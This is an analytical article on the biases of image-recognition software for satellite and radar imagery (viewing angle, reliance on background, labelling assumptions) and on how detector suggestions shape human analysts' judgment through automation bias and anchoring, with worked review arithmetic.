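With radar, the angle from which the sensor looks down is another source of bias. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to name 40 types of civilian vehicle from some angles and tested them at others. Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89% accurate at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

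An analyst can see these gaps only in the software's counts. Suppose the software marks a dozen aircraft at an airfield every week until the first snowfall, and then marks four. Either most of the aircraft have left or the software has stopped detecting them, and someone should look at the image before reporting a departure.

The obvious remedy is to add training images from the missing condition. How closely the images match that condition matters more than how varied they are. A network trained only on images from 30 degrees got 71% right at 45 degrees. When Shaya replaced half of those training images with images from 15 degrees, accuracy at 45 degrees fell to 64%.

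Buyers often can't use public tests to check whether software is less accurate in some regions than in others. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) reviewed the public collections for detecting shadows in overhead images and found that none designates separate regions for training and testing. Recent methods score within about a point of each other on the main collection, but those scores don't measure how well any of the methods would work in a new country.

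### Rare objects and missing negative examples

Common objects shape a detector's weights far more than rare ones do. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) uses a dataset of 30,874 labelled aircraft, of which 58% are military, 28% are civil and 14% are helicopters. Helicopters are also the smallest objects, covering about 1.1% of the image on average, compared with 1.9% for military aircraft. If a detector does badly on helicopters, the tester should check how it does on aeroplanes of similar size before blaming the shortage of examples.

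Adding training images of common vehicle types can make the software less accurate on rare ones. In another of Shaya's experiments, the training images for a few vehicle types all came from angles at least 45 degrees away from the test angle. The network identified these vehicles correctly 22% of the time when every other type had the same gap, but only 9% of the time when the other types had training images from the test angle, because it assigned most of the vehicles to types it had been trained on from that angle. An agency that fills its library with whatever is easy to photograph may therefore be making the software less accurate on the vehicles the agency most wants to find.

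Intelligence agencies have particular trouble filling these gaps. Pierson writes that the relevant imagery is scattered across classification levels, restricted compartments and organisations. Secrecy rules, Pierson adds, routinely keep developers from the images they need for retraining. Developers without access also can't carry out the most informative step of the procedure, which is to look at the errors.

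Pierson also stresses negative examples, images that don't contain the object, which often matter as much as positive ones. The useful negatives are look-alikes, such as the long white roof that the software mistakes for an aircraft. Analysts have little reason to file a report on a roof, so an archive of finished reports will contain few such images. When the same kind of roof repeatedly sets off false alarms, a likely cause is that the training data lacks negative examples of it. Detections that analysts have rejected can readily supply these examples, as long as someone has checked that the rejections were right.

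When the stock of images is limited, finer distinctions leave fewer images for each label. According to *Point, click, destroy*, training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Suppose an agency has 10,000 images of tanks and wants to tell the T-72 from the T-90, with five variants of each. That leaves 1,000 images per variant. Dividing those among three kinds of terrain and two sensors leaves about 167 for each combination, and a real collection would be much less even. The analyst may notice that the software never uses a rare variant's label and gives everything the common one. If the agency can't get more images, it is more honest to merge the variants and report "tank".

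### Labels that repeat the labellers' assumptions

A labeller may well call a plain white transport aircraft military at an air base and civil at a commercial airport. The network then learns to treat location as evidence of whether an aircraft is military or civil, even though that link came from the labeller's assumption.

This can happen even when labellers are careful. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024), a study of street scenes, points out that the true label is not always visible in the image, so even experts' error-free labels are partly subjective. Labels can also depend on the labeller's job. *OmniEye* (2026) describes an informal session in which people reviewed two recordings from police body cameras. Those thinking about procedure and liability grouped the recordings as traffic stops with uncooperative drivers, while those thinking about tactics saw nothing in common between them.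 Similarly, an imagery analyst who works on air defence and one who works on disaster relief could label the same row of trucks differently.

One person's labels can also change over time. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the annotator whose labels served as the reference graded 232 photographs by how badly cloud obscured the view. Grading them again three months later, the annotator changed 54% of the exact labels. Among the photographs that received a visibility grade both times, 89% stayed on the same side of a good-or-poor split. The coarse labels were much more stable than the fine ones, which is another reason to be wary of a training set with dozens of closely related types.

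To find assumptions of this kind, the tester can split results by type of site. If the same model of aircraft is labelled "military" at bases and "civil" at airports, the label depends on the site. The usual remedy is to have two groups label independently. *BD Open LULC Map* (2025), a land-cover map of Dhaka, used this method and sent the areas of disagreement to experts. The experts also labelled the areas where the groups had agreed, and confirmed nearly all of those labels. But an aircraft's owner, unlike most land cover, often can't be identified from above, and two groups who share a false assumption about it will agree on the wrong label. For a sample of aircraft, the agency could show some labellers only the aircraft, cropped out of its surroundings, and see whether their labels differ from those of labellers who saw the whole image.

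### Categories that force a choice

The aircraft collection with 58% military aircraft has only three categories: civil, military and helicopter. A military helicopter fits two of them. A civilian cargo aircraft chartered by an army arguably does too, and an aircraft under cloud may fit none. The labeller still has to pick a category, and afterwards nobody can tell a guess from a firm identification.

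When software uses softmax scoring to label an aircraft "military" or "civil", evidence against "military" counts as evidence for "civil". If the image gives no clue, the network tends to give the label that was more common in its training data. This bias is serious when the label may mark something as a possible target. An analyst may notice that the label for the same parked aircraft changes from one day's image to the next, or may find nothing in the image that could justify the label.

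Adding an "unclear" category helps, and people seem to want one. In *OmniEye*, the two annotators marked 34 and 23 stretches of video as impossible to assess, although their label set had no such category. People can also use the category consistently. *BD-SAT* (2024), an earlier land-cover collection from Dhaka, includes an "unrecognized" class, and the two groups labelling it agreed on about 99% of those pixels after a second round.

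Tired labellers may mark every hard case "unclear", including the cases most needed to train the software. Written rules help limit this, as does counting how often each labeller uses "unclear". A cleaner solution is to separate what the image shows from what someone infers. For example, the software labels an aircraft "Il-76" and leaves the owner blank until an analyst has evidence from elsewhere.

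### Reliance on surroundings instead of the object

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognition on MSTAR, the collection of 1990s images from which Ramirez and colleagues took their vehicles. Modern networks name the right vehicle about 99% of the time. Shaya blacked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still picked the right vehicle from ten options 73% of the time. It could do so because the training and test images show the same ground, a problem researchers had identified two decades earlier.

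A more varied collection did not solve this. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) set out to improve on earlier collections, which came mostly from open places such as grassland, by photographing vehicles in cities, factories, woods and other settings. It covers the 40 vehicle types that Shaya used for the angle tests. With the vehicle hidden, a network still got 63% right on the standard split, where guessing would give 2.5%. Accuracy on whole images was 97% in the scenes used for training and 23% in new ones. Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy in new scenes to 31%, so the background had been lowering it.

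Blacking out the object or moving it can test for this problem. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied nine models that compare images from before and after a disaster and grade the damage to each building. The models were 94 to 96% accurate on buildings in the same state as most of their neighbours, but they missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones, the pattern a single missile strike would leave.

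To test whether such buildings were just harder to see, the researchers pasted buildings into other neighbourhoods without changing their pixels. They tested seven of the models and left out floods. When they moved an intact building to a badly damaged area, the models labelled it damaged in 73 to 87% of cases. When they removed the building, the models still reported damage at 56 to 89% of the empty spots.

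A detector that relies on surroundings in the same way might mark an aircraft on an empty parking stand and miss one on a motorway. For an analyst, labels on bare ground are therefore the clearest sign of this bias. Cropping the image tightly around each building made a model almost unaffected by moving buildings to new surroundings, but lowered its overall score from 0.785 to 0.744 because the surroundings carry information. Guo and colleagues therefore kept each existing model and combined it with two small ones, one given only the building and the other trained on buildings with swapped surroundings. This left overall scores level or slightly better and removed 8 to 18% of the errors on buildings that differ from their neighbours. Each extra model trains in under an hour on one processor.

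Context should not be removed altogether. The standard damage scale defines flood damage partly by the water around a building, so a model that ignores the surroundings gets the answer wrong. Guo and colleagues switch off their correction for floods. Similarly, the vehicles around an aircraft are good evidence when an analyst is judging what a unit is doing, but poor evidence of the aircraft's type.

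### Equipment that has changed since training

Vehicles change in ways that are obvious from above. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that the versions of the T-72 in MSTAR differ in fittings such as side skirts, and warns that vehicles in the field may differ significantly from the 3D models developers use to make artificial training images. Equipment changes faster in war, and according to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven's algorithms struggled in Ukraine with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

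Owners also conceal equipment and build decoys, so the most important objects may be the ones that least resemble the training images. More training helps up to a point, but a second sensor or a separate source is usually a better check, because concealment or a decoy that works in one kind of image may not work in another.

A model may be out of date if a type of equipment fades from its detections while other sources still report it, or if the scores for that type sink over several months. The remedy is a steady supply of new labelled images, but Pierson complains that American procurement hinders this because approval freezes a model and each update then has to wait. One way around this is for users to train their own models. An official told Defense One that in 2025 NGA was testing GAMBLER, a system that lets troops build models from what their drones and handheld sensors record. Images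 from the same place and week should closely match those the troops need to search, but a small unit will have few of them and probably nobody free to label a separate test set.

### Whether large pretrained models have narrowed the gaps

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on huge numbers of images, often without labels, and adapt it with a smaller labelled set. Pierson expects such models to transfer to new sensors and environments with less labelling. In the evidence so far, they narrow the gaps on average but leave large ones in particular places.

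*GeoBS* (2025) found significantly less geographic bias in large pretrained models than in models built for a single task. But more accurate models were not always less biased. The model CROMA was almost always more accurate than SatMAE, yet its errors were far more concentrated in certain places.

*FairRSFM* (Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026) compared three pretrained models, all from 2024 or earlier, on test images sorted by ecological region. On a land-cover test, SatMAE scored 94% overall but 74% in its worst region, dense forest. That region had only 25 test images, so a few of them could account for much of the gap. The evidence is stronger for a crop-mapping test, where Prithvi-EO-2.0 scored 27% overall and 18% on 124 test images from dry regions.

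Pretraining on radar images may make a network rely more on the background. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, which had been pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. On ordinary tests it matched the network pretrained on everyday photographs. With the vehicle hidden, it scored 4 to 6 points higher, so it had learned more from the background. In new scenes its accuracy was only 17%. These results cover one model with one training recipe, and the official ATRNet-STAR results rank the two networks in the opposite order in new scenes, though both score below 20%.

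### What the remedies cost

Adding more varied data works best when someone has first identified what the training data lacks. Panev and colleagues added about 2,000 real images from each weak scene type, less than a tenth of the original training data. Average precision rose in eight of the nine cases, by up to 13 points, although they measured this on their artificial scenes. For two of the three detector types, adding the same number of randomly chosen images made results worse in most scene types.

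Labelling is the main expense. The checkers approved 4,101 vehicles in the industrial images. Drawing boxes around these by hand would take about 30 hours at the 26 seconds per box that the researchers cite. Approving or rejecting the software's 8,482 proposals at one second each takes less than two and a half hours. This faster method leaves out any object the software failed to propose, so it is a poor way to collect examples of the objects that software misses.

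Reweighting needs no new images. The training program counts errors on a weak group more heavily, so that an aircraft missed on snow might count as much as five missed on concrete. Hossain and colleagues tried several versions, and none was best in every case. With one of them, SatMAE's score in its worst region rose from 74% to 90%, while its overall score fell from 94% to 91%. An agency with northern airfields would accept that trade if it held up on more than 25 images. A different method, which removes regional patterns from the network's internal description of an image, helped Prithvi on one task but lowered both its overall and its worst-region scores on another. Reweighting also adds no information, so if there are only thirty snow images and each counts ten times, the network may memorise them.

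When real examples are scarce, a network can be retrained on artificial ones, but it often learns features of the artificial images that don't help with real ones. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on moderately darkened images. Recall on the darkest artificial images rose from zero to between 6% and 19%, but some detectors got worse in other conditions, and there was no benefit on real night images. Guo and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had retrained on images with a single damaged building pasted in. It found 88% of the pasted buildings, but retraining had not improved its performance on real buildings that differed from their neighbours. After any retraining, the agency therefore has to test every group again on real images, including the groups that were fine before.

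Restricting use requires no engineering. The agency tells analysts not to use the detector on snow, and they search those tiles themselves or turn to radar. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tiles show snow, searching them at 30 seconds each takes one analyst more than eight hours. Searching by hand may be worthwhile for a few airfields but impossible for a whole region. The display also has to mark the skipped tiles "not searched", because otherwise they look the same as tiles that the detector searched and found empty.

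## How software suggestions change an analyst's judgment

An analyst who knows that the detector does badly on snow may still treat an unmarked snowy tile as empty, and so miss an object that the software missed. Analysts can also trust the software too little. After spending a morning dismissing forty white roofs that it wrongly marked, an analyst may dismiss a marked aircraft parked beside the forty-first. Psychologists first studied these errors in aviation, and later experiments have tested radar analysts, army cadets and pathologists.

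### The biases and how they differ

Automation bias, or relying on software more than its accuracy warrants, takes two forms. In an error of commission, the analyst acts on a wrong suggestion, for example by accepting the software's label when it marks a long white roof as a transport aircraft. In an error of omission, the analyst fails to act because the software gave no prompt, for example by scrolling past an Il-76 parked on snow in a tile the software left unmarked.

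Accepting a label unchecked makes sense when errors are rare enough and do little enough harm, so it is not in itself a bias. The clearest sign of bias is when a person answers correctly alone but then gets the same answer wrong when using the software.

Algorithm aversion is the rejection of correct advice. When frequent false alarms cause it, researchers call it the cry-wolf effect. Spain (2009) writes in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality* that it can also arise because people often expect machines to be perfect, so they remember a machine's errors and underestimate how reliable it is. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the case of Iran Air Flight 655, which the warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the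 plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that answer.

Anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer shown, affects counts as well as labels. Suppose the software counts 12 aircraft at an airfield where there are 16. An analyst who recounts with 12 in mind may stop at 13. This error is harder to spot than when an analyst simply accepts the software's count, because the records will show that the analyst checked and corrected it.

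Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an answer one already has, or to give such evidence too much weight. An analyst who sees the software's label "transport aircraft" may look for cargo beside the aircraft, find some, and never take the wing measurements that would have shown it was a bomber. Confirmation bias differs from anchoring in that it affects where people look next rather than how far they move from a starting point.

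Paik and Pirolli (2012), in *Cognitive biases in a geospatial intelligence analysis task*, built a computer model of an analyst estimating which insurgent group is likely to attack. The simulated analyst showed anchoring bias when weighing new evidence and confirmation bias when choosing what to look for. This shows that ordinary processes of memory and learning could produce both biases in this kind of work, but a simulation can't show how often real analysts make these errors.

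### More hits without better judgment

Software can raise the number of targets an analyst finds without making the analyst any better at recognising them. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested this with 12 Israeli Air Force radar analysts in *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*. They pasted between 10 and 18 vehicles from MSTAR, a collection of 1990s radar images, into each background scene. Some were targets and the rest were distractors, and the analysts had to mark every vehicle they thought was a target.

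In half of the trials, red rectangles around some of the vehicles simulated the output of recognition software. The researchers told the analysts what share of the rectangles were right: 80%, 50% or 33%. They call this figure reliability, but it is the same as precision. Each set of images with rectangles had a matching set of mirror images without them.

| Precision of the aid | Targets marked without aid | Targets marked with aid | Distractors marked without aid | Distractors marked with aid |
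|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

With the best aid, the analysts marked 13 more of every 100 targets, but also 10 more of every 100 distractors. Results like these depend on how well an analyst can tell targets from distractors and how much evidence the analyst wants before marking something. Wanting less evidence is like lowering a detector's threshold, which increases both the targets found and the false alarms. The researchers used a standard statistical method to separate the two factors and found no significant change in the analysts' ability to tell targets from distractors at any level of precision.

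The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest change in ability. The effect on false alarms was only borderline statistically significant. The unaided results also varied, from 58% to 69% of targets, so the researchers compared each aided set with its own mirror images rather than with the other sets.

The bottom row of the table is the most worrying for anyone searching for rare objects, because the analysts found fewer targets with the 33% aid than with no aid. The detector in the invented case has a similar precision, 31%. Suppose its analysts become stricter in the same way when they hear that two thirds of its detections are false. At the unaided rates in the bottom row, they would accept 59 of the 90 aircraft on their screens and 51 of the 198 false alarms. At the aided rates, they would accept 47 aircraft and 41 false alarms. They would miss 12 more aircraft to avoid 10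 false alarms, and if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the harm would far outweigh the benefit.

Setter and colleagues suggest that the same tendency could be useful if the software gave each object a trustworthy score. Analysts could then demand less evidence for high-scoring vehicles, most of which would be real targets, and find more targets without the extra false alarms.

The effect of a confidence score depends on how people read it. Spain asked 115 participants to look for hidden targets in simulated radar images with help from an aid that stated its confidence as 75%, 50% or 25%. Some were told that the aid was an expert system, others that it was a novice. Participants raised more false alarms when the stated confidence was higher and when the aid was described as an expert. Both descriptions had the most influence when the images were poor. Participants also seemed to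 judge the confidence ratings by rules of thumb instead of working out what each one implied, so their trust was inappropriate when the rating was low.

### Why misses are harder to catch than false alarms

An analyst can check a marked object at a glance but has to search the whole image to find an unmarked one. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2022) measured this difference at Sandia National Laboratories. Participants, mostly online workers, looked for a T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars, all in shades of grey on a cloudy grey background. In some conditions, boxes on the image simulated a detector's output.

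Even without boxes, people correctly judged 90% of the images with no target but only 72% of those with a target. With boxes, they corrected the simulated detector's false alarms more often than its misses, and they often failed to find more than half of the targets it had left unmarked.

A second experiment with Israeli radar analysts had similar results. In *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2008), 25 analysts marked targets in 72 images with a simulated aid that marked 80% of the targets and had a precision of 80%. The researchers excluded five analysts who knew too little about radar targets. The other 20 marked about 79% of all the targets and 84% of those the aid had marked, which implies that they found only about 59% of the targets the aid had missed.

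The analysts also accepted about 40% of the distractors that the aid had wrongly marked, compared with 26 to 27% of distractors overall. They rejected most of the aid's false alarms, so they weren't simply copying it, but its marks did seem to influence them. There was no unaided comparison this time, so the gaps could also have arisen because the aid's correct marks fell on easier targets and its wrong ones on more confusing distractors.

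The researchers tracked the eye movements of nine of the analysts, who looked at marked targets for an average of 3.6 seconds and at unmarked ones for 2.7 seconds. For distractors, the averages were 3.3 seconds when marked and 2.2 seconds when unmarked. The aid therefore affected the analysts' attention as well as their decisions, although they still spent a fair amount of time looking at unmarked vehicles.

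The analysts never looked at about 6% of the vehicles. The software's marks made no difference to which ones they skipped, so trust in the aid can't explain these misses. The analysts looked at some other vehicles twice, and the researchers suspect they were losing track of what they had already inspected. An agency that blames every overlooked aircraft on automation bias may therefore try to fix the wrong problem.

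### What different displays changed

The same experiment compared a magnifier that moved across the image with a window at the side that showed part of the image enlarged. Of the 25 analysts, 19 preferred the moving magnifier, mainly because they didn't have to look away from the scene. But the analysts' hits and false alarms were almost identical with both tools, so their preference didn't reflect a difference in accuracy.

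The researchers also tested an information window that showed a photograph, a radar image and sketches of each type of vehicle. It did not significantly affect accuracy and may have slowed people down. In the eye-tracking sessions, analysts skipped more vehicles when the window was available.

The way that window opened shows how a display can encourage confirmation bias. If an analyst clicked on a distractor that the aid had wrongly marked, the window opened with pictures of one of the three target vehicles. The analyst could scroll to the other types, but the first pictures showed the wrong type of vehicle. The researchers did not measure this effect separately. An agency that links its detector to a library of reference images could easily repeat this design without noticing the risk, because opening the library at the software's label seems like a helpful shortcut.

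The display showed both the analysts' own marks and the aid's marks in red. Several analysts warned that this could cause mistakes and asked for two colours.

### Less checking as the software improves

On the Sandia letter task, people working without a detector were right 79% of the time. The researchers then simulated detectors with accuracies from 50% to 95%, and people did better with every one of them, even the one that was wrong half the time. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, which describes these experiments in more detail, explains that the targets were hard to find, so a correct box helped a great deal. A wrong box did less harm because anyone who looked inside it carefully could see that the shape was not a T.

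This seems to conflict with the Israeli result, where an aid with a precision of 50% did nothing for hits and one with 33% reduced them. The tasks differ in what makes them hard. The letter T is difficult to find and easy to recognise, while the radar analysts could see the vehicles and had trouble telling which ones were targets. A box solves the problem of finding an object, but it is much less help with recognising one. For an agency, this suggests that a mediocre detector could still be useful for finding aircraft in a large desert, and that the same detector may be of little use for telling a transport from a bomber. (The percentages also measure different things. Sandia's are the share of images with a correct output, so they can't be compared directly with precision.)

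People got better overall results with better detectors, but they caught a smaller share of the detectors' errors. They also answered faster, which suggests they were checking less. Sandia found the same pattern whether the simulated detector made both kinds of error or only one. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite similarly reports that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

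Checking a more accurate detector less carefully becomes dangerous when its accuracy drops. In an invented example, an older detector labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and analysts catch 60% of its 200 errors, so 80 get through. A newer detector labels 950 correctly. Analysts catch only 40% of its 50 errors, but just 30 get through, so the newer detector is clearly better. If its accuracy then falls to 800 out of 1,000 in winter and analysts still catch only 40% of its errors, 120 get through, 50% more than with the older detector at the same accuracy.

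The analysts' habits were reasonable for the autumn, and nothing on the screen showed that conditions had changed. Gastelum and colleagues recommend lowering the detector's threshold because people are bad at finding rare misses.

### Changing a right answer to a wrong one

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future army officers are more or less prone to these biases than civilians. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the task in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had some university education.

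Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After answering, they usually received advice from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and could keep their answer or change it. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers measured bias only in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice.

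In these rounds, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. Algorithm aversion was 44.4% among cadets and 45.1% among the public. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that cadets resist bad advice better than the public does, and that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

These percentages are hard to interpret. The paper describes them as shares of the rounds in which AI advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But there were 516 such rounds for the cadets, about as many as one would expect for *all* the easier rounds with AI advice. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which comes to about 524 rounds. The public's total of 1,592 is also close to the expected number.

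If so, only about half of those rounds had wrong advice. Participants had no chance to follow a wrong suggestion in the other half, and leaving those rounds out roughly doubles the rates, to about 8% and 18%. This would explain the paper's statistical estimates of automation bias, which are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The model behind them uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets still do better, and these higher figures are a better guide to what happens when software is wrong.

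The same arithmetic makes the aversion figures doubtful. If about half of the rounds had correct advice, then aversion in 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions, which is hard to believe. More likely, the count includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and so had nothing to change. The experiment may be good evidence about automation bias, but it can't support the conclusion that aversion is more common.

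In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the public got 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice, so some of the public's apparent bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer. The difference in bias between the two groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

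The cadets had more training in both warfare and AI, and they took the test three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't show which of these factors caused the difference in results. It also couldn't test errors of omission, because participants always had an aircraft to judge.

Whether the advice came from AI or from a person made little difference to either group, so some of what the experiment calls automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still being tested. The researchers treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was reasonable given the description, but the advice was equally accurate in both cases. Analysts who are told that a model is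 accredited may likewise follow its advice more often, even on imagery where it performs badly.

### How far a suggestion pulls an estimate

Counts and measurements are good for studying anchoring because they show how far a person moved. Researchers often use a figure called the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

If an analyst counts 20 aircraft, the software counts 30, and the analyst then reports 25, the analyst has given the software's count a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the software, and a weight of 1 means the analyst adopted its answer.

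In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how AI suggestions affect the judgment of 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with AI estimates on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The task is a useful comparison for imagery analysis because it also involves judging small objects in a large image.

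The AI reduced the professionals' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But their final estimates depended almost as much on the AI (a weight of 0.44) as on their own earlier estimates (0.55). Under time pressure, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.48 for the AI and 0.50 for their own estimates.

If an adviser is as accurate as you are and works independently, averaging your two estimates is the best approach, so a weight near one half is not in itself a bias. But people still moved towards the AI's estimates, though less strongly, when those estimates were worse than their own, which suggests anchoring.

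An inaccurate AI estimate can turn a right decision into a wrong one. One genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Suppose the true figure is 18%, the pathologist first estimates 20% and the AI estimates 40%. If the pathologist then revises the estimate to the midpoint, 30%, they will wrongly approve the sample. The researchers counted 38 cases, or 7% of the 560 aided estimates, in which a professional moved from the right side of the 25% line to the wrong side after seeing the AI's estimate. In 29 other cases, the AI's estimate moved someone from the wrong side to the right one.

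The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but switches to its side of the line did slightly more harm than good. Similarly, if an agency's report depends on whether a base has more than, say, ten aircraft, software could make the counts more accurate on average without improving the answers to that question.

The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among cases where it could have misled someone must be higher. But nobody in the study did the task twice without AI. People who repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks often give a different answer anyway, and some will cross the line by chance. This could also explain some of the apparent pull towards the AI, because a second estimate that happened to be closer to the truth would often be closer to the AI's estimate too.

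Harmful changes were larger under time pressure, but no more frequent. After a harmful change, the final estimate was off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. With only 19 cases in each group, that difference is suggestive at best.

### Do results from novices apply to professionals?

Most of the evidence comes from people who don't do this work for a living. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 41 papers and found that only 12 had tested the system's intended users. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have a reason to accept whatever the software suggests.

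All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. A few studies of experts on realistic tasks did find it, but the evidence was weaker. These results are a good reason not to apply the Sandia percentages directly to an intelligence agency, but they don't show that expertise itself protects people, because the experts also had more reason to care about the answer. The survey, which covers many kinds of data analysis, also warns that searching through images can tire people and make them look only at what the software has highlighted.

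In a Sandia study, Gastelum and colleagues showed photographs of towers and chimneys to online workers and a small number of the laboratory's nuclear specialists, and asked whether each photograph contained a cooling tower with the typical curved shape. A simulated detector was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the online workers did worse than they had with no detector, but the specialists did not. The specialists still benefited when it was right.

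The experiment included so few specialists that it could easily have missed a small harmful effect. The task was also easy for them, since people who work with nuclear facilities can recognise a cooling tower at a glance. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, another Sandia paper, found that the effects of such an aid differed between a nuclear task and a general search task, so a result from one kind of task may not hold for another.

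The Israeli radar analysts were also professionals doing a version of their own job. Yet the aid changed how readily they marked a target, and in the second experiment they accepted about 40% of its false alarms. The likely reason is that the task was hard for them, since they had found only 58 to 69% of the targets without an aid. The pathologists were experienced too, and they were also estimating something hard to judge by eye. Expertise seems to protect people mainly when it lets them check the software's answer quickly and confidently.

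If that is right, wrong labels could mislead the same analyst more easily on some images than on others. Someone who has studied Russian transports for ten years will probably reject a wrong label on a clear photograph of an Il-76, but may accept one on a radar image or on a new type of aircraft. Gastelum and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear inspectors, who may decide more like novices when they face unfamiliar equipment.

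The more experienced pathologists did rely less on the AI. The weight they gave to it fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four experience bands, from under 5 years to over 15. Pathologists who were more confident in their own unaided estimates also gave it slightly less weight. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an analyst's certainty about a checked label may partly come from the software. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that relying less on the AI is a disadvantage when it is right. An experienced analyst may therefore catch more of the software's errors but also reject more of its correct suggestions.

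Other studies of health professionals suggest the effect is real but moderate. A 2012 review cited in the pathology study found that wrong advice led professionals to change a correct judgment in 6 to 11% of cases across several specialties. A later meta-analysis found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. Most of this research involved decisions such as whether to prescribe a drug, and little involved images.

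The experiments also leave out much of what makes imagery analysis difficult. Every radar scene in the Israeli experiments contained at least ten vehicles, whereas 99 out of 100 tiles in the invented search are empty. The longer Israeli experiment took each analyst no more than two hours. None of the participants had spent months with a detector that was nearly always right, so we can't tell from these results how much less carefully they would check it after that long.

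## Organising human review so that it catches errors

In the invented case, the software marks 288 tiles and 90 of them contain a transport aircraft, so a detection has a 31% chance of being right. An analyst's confirmation should raise that chance only if the analyst judges the tile independently of the software.

Suppose an analyst looks at every detection, recognises 85% of the aircraft and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms. The chance that a confirmed label is right is then

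$$\frac{0.85 \times 90}{0.85 \times 90 + 0.10 \times 198} = \frac{76.5}{76.5 + 19.8} = 79\%$$

Now suppose the same analyst accepts half of the labels without looking. Those labels contribute 45 aircraft and 99 false alarms. The analyst checks the rest as carefully as before, which adds 38.25 aircraft and 9.9 false alarms. The chance that a confirmed label is right is now

$$\frac{45 + 38.25}{(45 + 38.25) + (99 + 9.9)} = \frac{83.25}{192.15} = 43\%$$

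Either way, the file will say that an analyst confirmed the label, and a reader can't tell which figure applies.

The same arithmetic works for a second analyst of equal skill:

| Review | Aircraft kept | False alarms kept | Chance a kept label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| One analyst checks everything | 77 | 20 | 79% |
| One analyst accepts half unseen | 83 | 109 | 43% |
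| Two check everything, both must confirm | 65 | 2 | 97% |
| The second accepts half of the first's confirmations unseen | 71 | 11 | 87% |
| Two check everything, either may confirm | 88 | 38 | 70% |

Requiring two confirmations loses 25 of the 90 aircraft, so it suits a list of targets better than a warning system. The rows for two careful analysts are calculated as if their errors were unrelated. A roof that fools one analyst will often fool the other, so the gain from a second opinion will be smaller than those rows show.

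### Judging before seeing the label

A displayed answer can strongly influence even experts. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms shown with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that the least experienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, while the most experienced graded 82% and 46% correctly. These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, rather than with no suggestion, so part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave.

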